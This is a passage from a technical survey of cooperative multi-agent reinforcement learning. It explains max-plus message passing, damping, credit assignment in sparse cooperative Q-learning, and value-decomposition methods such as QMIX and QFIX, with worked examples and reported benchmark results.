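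This guarantee is stronger than that of a simple local search. On the ring of four, a team that changes one action at a time can get stuck at (0, 0, 0, 1), worth 10. Max-plus cannot have a fixed point there with a single best action for each agent, because the whole team forms one cycle. If every pair of agents shares an edge, the guarantee covers only changes by up to three agents. In Weiss and Freeman's test on a 3 × 3 grid, max-product found the best assignment in 99 per cent of runs and the second best in the rest, while a greedy method that changed one variable at a time found the best in 44 per cent.

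A fixed point can still give a suboptimal joint action. *Tree consistency and bounds on the performance of the max-product algorithm* (Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky, 2004) describes a graph of four variables on which max-product can set every variable to 0 although the optimum sets them all to 1. The paper proves that a fixed point with no ties is either optimal or differs from every optimum in at least 2*g* − ⌊*g*/2⌋ − 1 variables, where *g* is the length of the shortest cycle. On a grid, where *g* is 4, at least five agents therefore play the wrong action if such a fixed point is not optimal. The paper also proves that every graph with finite payoffs has at least one fixed point, but the agents may never reach one, and in 2006 Kok and Vlassis knew of no algorithm that was guaranteed to.

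Ties are a minor problem on trees but a serious one on cycles. In one of Wainwright and colleagues' examples, three binary variables form a triangle. The objective strongly rewards variable 1 for differing from each of the other two, and weakly rewards variables 2 and 3 for differing from each other. After message passing, the values 0 and 1 are tied at every variable. Assigning values in the order 1, 2, 3, with each different from the one before it, gives (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1). Both are wrong because variables 1 and 3 are equal. The optima are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

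Some variants of the algorithm have stronger theoretical guarantees. Tree-reweighted belief propagation, for example, finds the optimum on any graph if there are no ties. *MAP Estimation, Linear Programming and Belief Propagation with Convex Free Energies* (Weiss, Yanover and Meltzer, 2012) extends the conditions under which such methods provably find the optimum. The general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to avoid ties on every graph.

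### Distributed constraint optimisation

Much of the later work on max-sum comes from research on distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs). In a DCOP, each agent controls one or more variables, and each constraint assigns a cost to every combination of values of the variables it involves. The agents look for the values with the lowest total cost. This is the same as looking for the best joint action if each agent has one variable, the variable's values are the agent's actions, and the costs are payoffs with the sign reversed. However, the costs in a DCOP are known, while agents in reinforcement learning have to estimate their payoffs and face a new problem of this kind in every state.

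Cohen, Galiki and Zivan (2020), in *Governing convergence of Max-sum on DCOPs through damping and splitting*, classify DCOP algorithms as complete or incomplete, and as search or inference. Complete algorithms always find the optimum but take exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete ones are faster but may miss it. In search algorithms, agents try out values and tell one another their choices. In inference algorithms, they exchange estimates of how good each value would be. Max-sum is an incomplete inference algorithm. Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008), in *Decentralised coordination of low-power embedded devices using the max-sum algorithm*, applied it to small, low-power devices, and others have proposed it for sensor networks, rescue teams and household appliances.

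DCOP researchers usually run max-sum on a factor graph. An agent's node sends each of its payoff functions the sum of the messages from its other functions. To compute its message to an agent, a function's node adds its own payoffs to the messages from the other agents in its scope, then maximises over those agents' actions. In practice, one of the agents involved does the function's computations. When payoffs are between pairs of agents, the two steps together give the max-plus message.

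*Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* uses such a graph for a problem where variable elimination is impractical. Each agent has private information, called its type, and must decide in advance what to do for each type it might have. A firefighter's type, for example, might be whether they see flames at a nearby house. The graph has a node for each type of each agent and a payoff function for each combination of the agents' types. If two agents have ten types and three actions each, eliminating one node creates a table with an entry for every way to assign actions to the other agent's ten types, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries, while a max-sum message still contains only three numbers. In the experiments, max-sum found near-optimal solutions and scaled to more agents, actions and types than several earlier methods.

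### Normalisation, damping and memory

The simplest repair deals with the growth of the messages by having each agent subtract the average of a message's entries before sending it. In the ring above, (10, 13), (23, 26) and (36, 39) all become (−1.5, 1.5), so the agents can see that the message has converged. Subtracting the same amount from every entry doesn't affect any agent's choice.

Even with normalisation, agents still count the same payoff repeatedly, and the problem gets worse when cycles meet. Zivan and colleagues give the example of a figure eight, in which two cycles share one agent. The shared agent has four neighbours and passes on what it receives from each to the other three. A number that goes around the graph can return three times as large, then nine times, and so on.

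Damping weakens this effect by mixing each new message with the previous one:

new message = λ × previous message + (1 − λ) × computed message

The damping factor λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a message's previous entry when it is averaged with the newly computed one. With λ = 0.7, a previous entry of 10 and a computed entry of 20 give 13. Zivan and colleagues tested max-sum on a problem with three variables and two adjacent cycles, where the lowest possible cost was 130. Max-sum did not converge without damping. With λ = 0.7 it reached the optimum after 23 iterations, and with λ = 0.3 it settled after 19 iterations on a solution with a cost of 132. They also prove that enough damping always leads to the optimum on chains and trees of cycles with symmetric constraints.

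On general graphs, damping makes convergence more likely but does not guarantee a good answer. At a fixed point the old and new messages are identical, so mixing them changes nothing, and wrong fixed points like the one in Wainwright and colleagues' four-variable graph remain. In the triangle with the oscillating agent, damping would make the messages settle, but at values that leave all three agents indifferent between their actions.

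The anytime version of max-plus handles oscillation by storing the best joint action found so far. After each iteration, a central program can evaluate u(a) for the current joint action and keep that action only if it beats the previous best. Without a central program, the agents need extra messages to make this comparison. Kok and Vlassis let any agent start an evaluation, for instance after a large rise in the values it receives. The agents hold their current actions fixed and add up their payoffs along a tree agreed in advance, with each agent counting half of every payoff it shares. The agent at the root then sends the total back to everyone. Storing the best joint action also means that one is available whenever a deadline arrives. Players in RoboCup's simulated football league, for example, have 100 milliseconds to send an action, and variable elimination produces no joint action until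 it finishes.

Cohen and colleagues found that, on most standard DCOP benchmarks, the best versions of max-sum used heavy damping and a memory. These versions did not converge, although researchers had generally assumed that max-sum works best when it does. Their changing messages led the agents through many good joint actions. Cohen and colleagues also split each constraint into two parts that add up to the original. When the parts were slightly unequal, damped max-sum found good solutions within a few iterations, even without a memory. They proved that damping slows max-sum down on trees but still lets it reach the optimum, so agents that know only their own neighbours can use damping without knowing whether the graph is a tree. The right amount of damping depends on the problem, and the earlier studies they review recommend factors from about 0.45 to 0.8.

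### Removing edges to get a guarantee

Bounded max-sum removes enough dependencies to turn the graph into a tree, solves the tree exactly, and calculates how much worse the solution can be because of the removal. Rogers, Farinelli and colleagues (2010), in *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination via the Max-Sum Algorithm*, remove the dependencies that have the least effect on the quality of the solution.

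The ring of four agents shows why it matters which edge the agents remove. A simple measure of an edge's importance is the difference between its highest and lowest payoffs, which is 3 for the edge between agents 2 and 4 and 4 for each of the others. Without the edge between 2 and 4, the best joint action is (1, 1, 1, 0), worth 11 on the remaining chain and 13 with the missing payoff restored. The missing edge can add at most 3 to any joint action, so the optimum of the full ring cannot exceed 11 + 3 = 14. This guarantees that 13 is within 1 of the optimum, and it is in fact the optimum. If the agents remove the edge between 3 and 4 instead, they get (0, 0, 0, 1), worth 10, and the upper limit is again 14.

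In *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination using the Max-Sum Algorithm*, Farinelli, Rogers and Jennings (2009) typically obtained solutions within 95 per cent of the optimum on artificial test problems. The typical guarantee was looser, with an approximation ratio of 1.23, meaning that the optimum was at most 1.23 times the value found. The guarantee can be much tighter on a suitable problem. In the 2011 version, solutions for mobile sensors measuring quantities such as temperature or gas concentration were guaranteed to be within 2 per cent of the optimum.

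### Speed and quality compared with variable elimination

Kok and Vlassis made the most direct comparison of max-plus with variable elimination in their 2006 paper. They ran both methods on the 3,000 random 15-agent graphs mentioned in the previous section, 100 for each number of edges from 8 to 37, so agents had an average of about one to five neighbours. They used three sets of payoffs on these graphs. The first had five actions per agent and payoffs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The second was the same except that one payoff on each edge came from a distribution ten times as wide. The third had ten actions per agent. Five actions per agent give about 30.5 billion joint actions, and ten give 10¹⁵. Max-plus ran for 100 iterations whether or not it had converged.

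Elimination was faster than max-plus on graphs with fewer than about 2.5 neighbours per agent. Above that density, its running time grew exponentially with the number of neighbours, while that of max-plus grew linearly. With five neighbours and five actions per agent, elimination took 23.8 seconds on average and max-plus took 10.18 milliseconds. With ten actions, the averages were 339.76 seconds and 31.61 milliseconds. The ten-action comparison favours elimination because it excludes the dense graphs on which elimination ran out of memory.

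Quality was measured on a scale from 0 for the worst joint action to 1 for the best, on which a random choice would average about 0.5. On graphs with fewer than two neighbours per agent, max-plus came close to the optimum within a few iterations. Its average quality fell as the graphs became denser and when the agents had more actions. The very large payoffs in the second set reduced this loss because they made some combinations clearly preferable and the messages oscillated less. Within a single run, max-plus swung widely between good and bad joint actions, which the averages do not show.

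The anytime version improved the results on all the graphs and found near-optimal joint actions in all three sets, although the denser graphs needed more iterations. Plain max-plus had therefore often reached good joint actions but not kept them. Kok and Vlassis needed the optimum for comparison, so for the densest graphs with ten actions, the results cover only the minority that elimination could solve.

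Message passing that takes a few milliseconds on one computer can still be a heavy load when separate agents have to send the messages over a network. With 37 edges and two messages per edge in each iteration, 100 iterations require 7,400 messages for a single joint action. In *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) consider it impractical to run max-sum through the whole team for every decision in most applications with limited computing power and bandwidth.

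## How are the local payoffs learned from reward?

Variable elimination and max-plus both need payoff functions. If the designer has a model of the environment, a linear program can calculate them. Otherwise the agents must estimate them from rewards, and the main difficulty is deciding how much of each error to assign to each local function.

### Calculating the payoffs from a known model

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. For a small MDP, the unknowns are the state values V(s), with one constraint for every state and joint action:

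V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Any values that satisfy all the constraints are at least as high as the optimal ones, so the lowest such values are optimal. The difficulty is the number of constraints. In the network problem that Guestrin and colleagues used in 2001, each machine has nine possible conditions, so thirty machines have more than 10²⁸ states. They also have over a billion joint actions.

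Writing V as a weighted sum of basis functions, Σ wⱼhⱼ, leaves only one unknown weight per basis function but just as many constraints. Guestrin and colleagues replace them all with a single constraint on the worst case:

0 ≥ max over s and a of [ R(s, a) + Σ wⱼ (γgⱼ(s, a) − hⱼ(s)) ]

Here gⱼ is the backprojection of hⱼ. The expression in brackets is a sum of local functions, so variable elimination can maximise it, treating state variables in the same way as actions. But the weights are still unknown, so elimination cannot fill its tables with numbers. Each table entry becomes a new unknown in the linear program instead. In the ring of four agents, for example, the entry e₄(0,0) was the larger of two sums. The linear program gives it two constraints:

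e₄(0,0) ≥ f₂₄(0,0) + f₃₄(0,0)

e₄(0,0) ≥ f₂₄(0,1) + f₃₄(0,1)

Eliminating the last variable leaves one unknown that is at least as large as the whole maximum, and a final constraint keeps it at or below zero. In their longer paper on factored MDPs, Guestrin and colleagues prove that exactly the same weights satisfy the small constraints and the original ones. The new program is larger for tiny problems, with 204 constraints instead of 80 for four machines in a ring and one administrator. But with *n* machines, it grows in proportion to *n*², while the original has (*n* + 1)2ⁿ constraints, or more than 22 million for 20 machines.

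The running time on a given type of network grew linearly with the number of agents, although one combination of network and basis functions could not be solved because its induced width was too large. The policies made intuitive sense. In a star-shaped network, the agents rebooted a faulty central server even when it was in the middle of a job, but let the outer machines finish their jobs or die first. There is no general guarantee that the chosen basis functions can approximate the true values well.

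Elimination can also check such constraints during learning. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) uses it to test a candidate solution and find a state where it violates a constraint. This takes polynomial time if an efficient elimination order is available.

### Sharing one error among all the local functions

Without a model, the agents can apply Q-learning to the sum of their local functions. In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin and colleagues give each agent a function Qⱼ of its own action, possibly a few other agents' actions, and part of the state. After every step, the team calculates one error from its total reward *r*:

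δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Variable elimination finds the maximum. The agents obtain Q(s, a) by adding up their local values for the actions they took, passing the partial sums along the graph. If the functions are tables, each agent then corrects the entry it used:

Qⱼ ← Qⱼ + αδ

Every function receives the same correction because raising any one of these entries by 1 raises the team's Q-value by 1. An agent with a neural network instead multiplies αδ by the gradient of its own function. The agents can therefore use different kinds of function without access to the details of their neighbours' functions, but they all need δ.

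Guestrin and colleagues could not guarantee that this rule converges, and their experiments in that paper tested another version of the method, which stores a set of transitions and fits all the weights together by solving linear equations. On networks of up to 18 machines, this version learned policies comparable to those from the linear program, which had used the model. It learned from about 600 transitions per machine, collected by acting at random, so the amount of data grew only linearly with the number of machines. This version needs a central computation during learning, so the results don't show how well the distributed rule works.

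### Giving each function its own error

Sparse cooperative Q-learning uses more information about the reward. Kok and Vlassis assume that each agent *i* receives its own reward Rᵢ and that the team's reward is the sum of these. The Q-learning update then splits term by term. The reward and the current Q-value are already sums. The maximum in the next state also becomes a sum once the agents have found the best joint action there, a*, because each local function contributes its value at a*. Matching the terms for each agent gives

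Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α [ Rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*) − Qᵢ ]

The update uses a function's value at a* even if its table contains a higher one, as the table for f₁₂ does in the ring of four. Using the higher value would credit the function with an outcome the team will not choose.

In the agent-based version, Qᵢ depends on the actions of agent *i* and all its neighbours. With four actions per agent, an agent with five neighbours needs 4⁶ = 4,096 entries per state. The edge-based version has one 16-entry function per edge, so the agents can use max-plus to find a*.

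Since rewards arrive per agent and not per edge, the edge-based version has to divide them. The edge update splits each agent's reward equally among its edges. If nᵢ is the number of agent *i*'s neighbours, the update is

Qᵢⱼ ← Qᵢⱼ + α [ Rᵢ/nᵢ + Rⱼ/nⱼ + γQᵢⱼ(s′, a*) − Qᵢⱼ ]

The agent update splits the errors instead of the rewards. It defines an agent's value Qᵢ as half the sum of the functions on its edges, calculates the agent's error δᵢ = Rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*) − Qᵢ, and divides that error equally among the edges:

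Qᵢⱼ ← Qᵢⱼ + α [ δᵢ/nᵢ + δⱼ/nⱼ ]

### One update with numbers

Suppose three agents form a chain, 1–2–3. For the actions they just took, Q₁₂ is 8 and Q₂₃ is 12, which total 20. The agents earn rewards of 4, 2 and 0, which total 6. In the next state, each edge contributes 10 to the value of the best joint action. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The team's error is 6 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 4.

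The edge update gives edge 1–2 all of agent 1's reward and half of agent 2's, so its error is 4 + 1 + 9 − 8 = 6. The error for edge 2–3 is 1 + 0 + 9 − 12 = −2. Under the agent update, the agents' errors are 4.5, 1 and −1.5, so the two edges' errors are 5 and −1. The table applies all three rules to the same edge functions.

| Rule | Error for Q₁₂ | Error for Q₂₃ | New Q₁₂ | New Q₂₃ | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
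| Coordinated reinforcement learning | 4 | 4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Edge update | 6 | −2 | 8.6 | 11.8 | 20.4 |
| Agent update | 5 | −1 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 20.4 |

Coordinated reinforcement learning raises Q₂₃ even though that edge yielded less than its current value predicted. If agent 3 had lost 4 points instead of earning nothing, the team's error would have been zero, and coordinated reinforcement learning would have changed neither function. The edge update would still have raised Q₁₂ to 8.6 and lowered Q₂₃ to 11.4.

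Both versions of sparse cooperative Q-learning change the total by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, as ordinary Q-learning would. Coordinated reinforcement learning changes it by 0.8 because it applies the whole error to each of the two functions.

### Twelve agents and 17 million joint actions

Kok and Vlassis compared the methods on a problem with a single state and 12 agents. Each agent had four actions, which gave 16,777,216 joint actions. They generated 480 random graphs with 7 to 30 edges. On each edge, one pair of actions gave a high reward, between 5 and 15. The reward was 0 if only one of the two agents played its part of that pair, and between 0 and 10 if neither did. Each agent received the sum of the rewards on its edges. The agents knew the graph but not the rewards, and they learned for 15,000 cycles with α = 0.2.

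The table shows the final team reward as a fraction of the optimum for the sparsest and densest graphs, and the average number of stored values for the densest graphs.

| Method | 1–2 neighbours on average | 4–5 neighbours on average | Stored values, 4–5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based, variable elimination | 1.000 | not run | 33,792 |
| Edge-based, agent update, variable elimination | 0.992 | 0.977 | 440 |
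| Edge-based, agent update, max-plus | 0.991 | 0.965 | 440 |
| Edge-based, edge update, max-plus | 0.986 | 0.926 | 440 |
| Random search with memory | 0.927 | 0.910 | – |
| Independent learners | 0.870 | 0.837 | 48 |
| Coordinated reinforcement learning | 0.411 | not run | 33,792 |

The agent-based version found the optimum on sparse graphs, but it learned more slowly than the edge-based versions and took more than a day on graphs with over three neighbours per agent. Replacing variable elimination with max-plus reduced the edge-based learners' reward only slightly and made them much faster on dense graphs.

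Random search with memory tries joint actions at random and keeps the best one. It tried fewer than one in a thousand of them, yet reached 0.910 of the optimum on the densest graphs, so a high score on this scale is less impressive than it looks. The best max-plus learner, at 0.965, closed about 61 per cent of the gap between random search and the optimum, while the edge update closed only 18 per cent. Independent learners did worse than random search. Random search does well here because there is only one state and the rewards are fixed. With many states, the team would have to repeat the search in each one, and with delayed rewards it couldn't judge a joint action by its immediate result.

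The agent update has an advantage over the edge update in this problem. Suppose agent 1 earns 10 with agent 2 and nothing with agent 3. The edge update credits 5 to each edge, so it would change the tables even if they were already correct. The agent update would leave correct tables unchanged because they give every agent an error of zero.

Coordinated reinforcement learning did about as well as choosing actions at random. Kok and Vlassis attribute this to its Q-values, which diverged because every local function received the whole team's reward. The learning rate also matters. With 12 local functions and α = 0.2, each update moves the total by 2.4 times the error. If the team repeats a joint action, an error of 10 becomes −14, then 19.6, and keeps growing. With a learning rate below 1/6, these errors would shrink. The experiment therefore does not show that a shared error is useless for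 assigning credit. Deep coordination graphs, which use neural networks as payoff functions, also train on the whole team's error.

### Eight sensors and two moving targets

In the second experiment, eight sensors stand in two rows of four, with three cells between the rows. Two targets move at random among the cells. At each step, a sensor can focus on the cell to its left, the cell to its right, or neither, and it loses 1 point each time it focuses. A target is hit when at least three of the four sensors around it focus on it. The third hit captures the target and earns three of the sensors 10 points each. A perfect team captures both targets in three steps and earns 42 points. There are only 37 states but 6,561 joint actions.

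Kok and Vlassis changed the original benchmark so that each sensor received its own reward, as their method requires. They left out coordinated reinforcement learning because its values diverged again. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 10,000 episodes over ten runs. The agents were still exploring, so even the optimal policy scored below 42.

| Method | Reward per episode | Steps per episode |
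|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 38.5 | 3.8 |
| Edge-based, edge update, variable elimination | 28.9 | 8.1 |
| Edge-based, edge update, max-plus | 27.7 | 8.8 |
| Edge-based, agent update, variable elimination | 25.8 | 8.4 |
| Agent-based, variable elimination | 24.8 | 6.4 |
| Edge-based, agent update, max-plus | 23.7 | 8.9 |
| One central learner | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Independent learners | 6.0 | 31.1 |

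The central learner's table has 242,757 entries. It found a combination of actions that captured the targets and kept using it, although some sensors lost points by focusing unnecessarily. The agent-based learner had a milder form of the same problem. Each of the four middle sensors has five neighbours, so its table has 729 entries per state. The agent-based learner captured the targets in fewer steps than the edge-based learners but wasted more points on focusing.

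The edge-based learners earned more overall, even though a capture takes three sensors and each of their payoff functions covers only two. When experience is limited, a simpler function that the agents can learn quickly may be better than an accurate one that takes longer to learn. Still, none of the learners came close to the optimum. The edge update beat the agent update here but lost to it in the first experiment, so neither way of dividing credit is always better. Kok and Vlassis could not say when their algorithms converge, or whether they converge to an optimal solution.

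### When is the split exact?

The 12-agent problem was designed so that the reward was a sum over the edges. In problems with many states, future rewards may not split in the same way, as when failures spread through the ring of computers.

For a fixed policy, the team's Q-function splits along the same edges as the rewards if each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and each agent chooses its action from its own state alone. Under these conditions, agent 3 has no influence on what agents 1 and 2 will do or where they will be, so the expected future total of a reward shared by agents 1 and 2 depends only on those two agents.

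A split into one function per agent can be exact even if the agents are not completely independent. In *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, Chen and Peng (2025) study the case where each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. They prove that the split is exact for all such rewards if and only if the transition probabilities under the policy are separable, meaning that they are a weighted sum of terms in which the agents move independently, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. Suppose a taxi company gives each order to one of two drivers at random. The drivers are not independent, because only one can take each order, but each has a 50 per cent chance of getting it wherever the other is, so the split is exact.

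If the transitions are not separable, the error of the split is at most

4γE(r₁ + r₂) / (1 − γ)²

where E is the distance to the nearest separable transitions, and r₁ and r₂ are the largest rewards the two agents can receive. The bound is often loose. With γ = 0.9, E = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, it is 7.2, while the team's value cannot exceed 20. Chen and Peng get a more useful result for index policies, which give each agent a score based on its own state and activate the agents with the highest scores. The error for N agents grows no faster than √N, so the error per agent shrinks as the team grows.

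These results concern a given policy, but Q-learning is used to find the optimal one. Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)*, note that the optimal value generally does not split even when all agents' transitions are independent. Agents that see the full state can predict one another's actions, so one agent's best action may depend on the states of all the others.

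For example, suppose agents 1 and 3 can each place a request now, and agent 2 can serve one request at the next step, which earns 5 points. The rewards involve only the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. If agent 2 chooses whom to serve by tossing a coin, then with γ = 0.9 each request is worth 2.25 and two are worth 4.5, so the value is a sum of separate terms, one for each request. An optimal agent 2 serves whichever agent has placed a request, so one request is worth 4.5 and a second adds nothing. The optimal Q-function therefore needs a payoff between agents 1 and 3, although no reward involves them both.

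Independent transitions are thus not enough to make the optimal Q-function split into local terms. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume such transitions when they learn a separate value function for each region. The total reward for any given sequence of states and actions always splits, and Scharpff and colleagues use this to search for optimal policies without splitting the optimal value. In some models where agents act only on local observations, the value does split exactly, but the best policy in those models typically earns less than one that uses the full state.

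An inexact split can still lead to the best joint action. Tang, Makar and colleagues study decisions such as which drugs to combine in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023). They give each part of the decision its own function of the full state. They show that this split is exact if the transitions, rewards and policy all divide into matching parts, and that none of these conditions is necessary.

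The errors from splitting a value into a sum of separate functions do the least harm when two actions reinforce each other. Suppose two yes-or-no choices are worth 0 if both are "no", 1 if only one is "yes" and 3 if both are. The best-fitting sum of two functions gives −0.25, 1.25 and 2.75. All three values are wrong, but the highest is still for the best combination, two "yes" choices. If two "yes" choices are worth only 0.5, the fitted values are 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so two "yes" choices still look best even though a single "yes" is worth more. In tests on simulated and real medical data, Tang and colleagues found that the split did better than a full table of combinations when data were scarce, even where their conditions did not hold perfectly.

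## What do methods that need no messages when acting give up?

If a team's value is a sum of one utility function per agent, its coordination graph has no edges and the agents need no messages to choose their actions. Several deep learning methods keep this property and allow value functions more complicated than a sum. But the agents may fail to learn joint actions that are rewarded only if everyone cooperates, and no agent can act on what another has seen.

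### The individual-global-max condition

Suppose agent *i* has a utility function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), where hᵢ is its own history of observations and actions, and the training algorithm has a Q-function Q(h, a) for the whole team. The individual-global-max condition (IGM) requires

arg max Q(h, a) = ( arg max Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, arg max Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Here arg max means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. If each agent maximises its own utility, the resulting joint action must also maximise the team's Q-function. Acting and computing a learning target then each require only one small maximisation per agent. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the utilities only rank an agent's actions and need not estimate future reward.

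Value decomposition networks (VDN) satisfy IGM by adding the utilities:

Q(h, a) = Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Each utility comes from a neural network that takes one agent's history as input. Training compares the sum of the utilities with the team's learning target and adjusts all the networks together.

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network *f* that depends on the state *s*:

Q(h, s, a) = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

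The inequality makes *f* monotonic, so raising one agent's utility never lowers the team's value. Suppose the agents start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to their own highest-utility actions. No switch lowers that agent's utility, so none lowers the team's value. The joint action in which every agent takes its highest-utility action is therefore at least as good as any other.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes how QMIX enforces the inequality. A second network takes the state as input and outputs the weights of the mixing network, and an absolute-value function makes them non-negative. The state doesn't pass through the mixing network, because the team's value may fall as some state variable rises. The state and the mixing network are used only in training, after which the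 agents keep just their utility functions.

Suppose two agents have two actions each, and the team earns 0 if both play their first action, 8 if both play their second, and 1 otherwise. Each agent's second action is better whatever its partner does, so QMIX can represent these payoffs exactly. VDN cannot, because a sum of utilities would need 0 + 8 to equal 1 + 1. If the 0 becomes a 2, each agent should match its partner. Its ranking of its own actions then depends on what the partner does, so QMIX cannot represent the payoffs exactly either. Utilities that favour the second action still satisfy IGM in this game, which illustrates the point in *QMIX* (2018) that monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for IGM.

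### A payoff matrix that misleads both methods

An inexact split can still lead to the best joint action, but it does not in the following game from *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Rows are agent 1's actions and columns are agent 2's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
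| B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

If all nine joint actions count equally, the sum of two utilities with the smallest squared error is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.1 | −4.8 | −4.1 |
| B | −4.8 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| C | −4.1 | −1.8 | −1.1 |

VDN's sum ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff over the partner's actions, which is −5.3 for A, −3 for B and −2.3 for C. VDN therefore chooses (C, C), worth 5, and gives its lowest value to (A, A), worth 8.

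The best monotonic fit also ranks (C, C) first. It gives 5 to (C, C), 1 to the other three combinations of B and C, and −8 to every joint action that involves A, with a total squared error of 326. The best monotonic fit that ranks (A, A) first gives it 8 and every other joint action −5, with an error of 410. QMIX's training objective therefore favours the wrong joint action, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

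### Two hunters

Averaging over a partner's random actions causes a failure called relative overgeneralisation, in which agents learn to avoid a good joint action because their partners did not cooperate during exploration. Böhmer and colleagues describe two hunters who have cornered a dangerous prey. Suppose a joint catch earns the team 10, a lone attempt costs it *p*, and each hunter has six actions, one of which is to attempt the catch. If the partner picks among its actions uniformly at random, an attempt is worth

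10/6 − 5p/6

on average, which is negative once *p* exceeds 2. Holding back is not free either, since the partner may attempt the catch alone, so it is worth −p/6. An attempt looks worse than holding back once *p* exceeds 2.5. With *p* = 5, the two averages are −2.5 and −0.83.

As each hunter learns to hold back, its partner has even less reason to attempt the catch. With *p* = 5, an attempt is worthwhile only if the partner also attempts it more than a quarter of the time. A payoff function for the pair would avoid this problem, because it stores the reward of 10 for a joint attempt separately from the penalty for a lone one.

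More exploration can help when the penalty is moderate. Tao and colleagues trained QMIX on a predator-prey task with eight agents and a penalty of 2. QMIX learned to catch the prey when the share of random actions fell over a million steps instead of 50,000, or when all actions stayed random during training. Both changes failed with a penalty of 5. This agrees with the two-hunter calculation, in which a fully random partner cooperates just often enough at *p* = 2 but not at *p* = 5.

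### Limits on values and limits on information

Agents with separate utilities can still play the best joint action in all these games. If each agent's utility is 1 for A and 0 for its other actions, the team plays (A, A). More generally, as Böhmer and colleagues acknowledge, utilities can express any deterministic joint policy in which each agent acts on its own history. At least one such policy is optimal for agents that cannot communicate. VDN and QMIX can therefore express a good policy even when they cannot express its value. But training finds the policy by fitting values, and a poor fit can lead to the wrong policy.

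Methods that send no messages when acting are also limited by what each agent can observe. Suppose one of two doors is open, each equally likely, and only agent 1 can see which. The team earns 10 if both agents go through the open door and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 has to guess, so the team earns at most 5 on average. One message from agent 1 would let the team earn 10 every time.

A better mixing network would not help agent 2, because the best joint action depends on agent 1's observation, which is not an input to agent 2's utility. No pair of utilities can therefore satisfy IGM for the true Q-function. Rashid and colleagues note the same limit for QMIX. If an agent cannot tell two states apart, its utility may rank its actions wrongly in one of them, even though the mixing network sees the full state during training.

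### Representing every function that satisfies IGM

Later methods aim to represent all value functions that satisfy IGM. QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns an unrestricted Q-function alongside the utilities. If ā is the joint action that the utilities favour, QTRAN requires

Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) = Q(a) if a = ā, and Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ Q(a) otherwise

The sum of the agents' utilities is highest at ā, where it equals the team's value. Elsewhere the sum is never below the team's value, so no other joint action is better than ā. In the three-action game, utilities of 4 for A and 2.5 each for B and C meet these requirements. The sums are 8 for (A, A), 6.5 if only one agent plays A, and 5 if neither does.

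Checking the requirements exactly would mean going through every joint action, so QTRAN only penalises violations in the sampled data. Rashid and colleagues report that this objective is hard to optimise and that QTRAN performed poorly on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of combat tasks where independent learners did well.

QPLEX builds the condition into the network. It splits each utility into its highest value, Vᵢ = max Qᵢ, and an advantage, Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ, which is zero for the agent's favourite action and negative for actions it ranks lower. Leaving out some additional weights and offsets, the team's value is

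Q(h, a) = Σ Vᵢ(hᵢ) + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

The weights λᵢ are positive, so any departure from the agents' favourite actions lowers the team's value. The weights depend on the whole joint action, so the drop can be any size. If two agents each have utilities of 4 for A and 3 for B and C, for example, the value of (A, A) is 8. A weight of 20 on the second agent's advantage of −1 gives −12 for (A, B), and weights of 1.5 on both agents' advantages give 5 for (C, C).

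Baisero and colleagues found that one weight for the whole team is enough. Their method, QFIX, uses

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) Σ Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + b(h)

where *w* is positive and *b* is the value of the best joint action. They prove that this form satisfies IGM and, apart from a technical condition, covers every function that does. The result requires *w* and *b* to take the agents' histories as input. Many implementations of QPLEX use only the state for its weights, which preserves IGM but loses full coverage.

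Baisero and colleagues tested QFIX as a correction to VDN and QMIX, along with a close variant modelled on QPLEX, in nine scenarios of SMACv2, a later version of SMAC with random unit types. The teams had 5, 10 or 20 units, and each method had five runs per scenario. Averaged over the scenarios, all three versions did at least slightly better than QPLEX and learned more stably. Adding QFIX also improved the results of VDN and QMIX. The extra capacity did not require a larger network. For 20 units of one race, the mixing part had 138,000 parameters in the VDN-based version, 201,000 in QMIX and 882,000 in QPLEX. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, the QMIX-based version did best on the three harder layouts. They caution that it is still unclear whether splitting the value function is the best approach to decentralised control.

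### Giving good joint actions more weight

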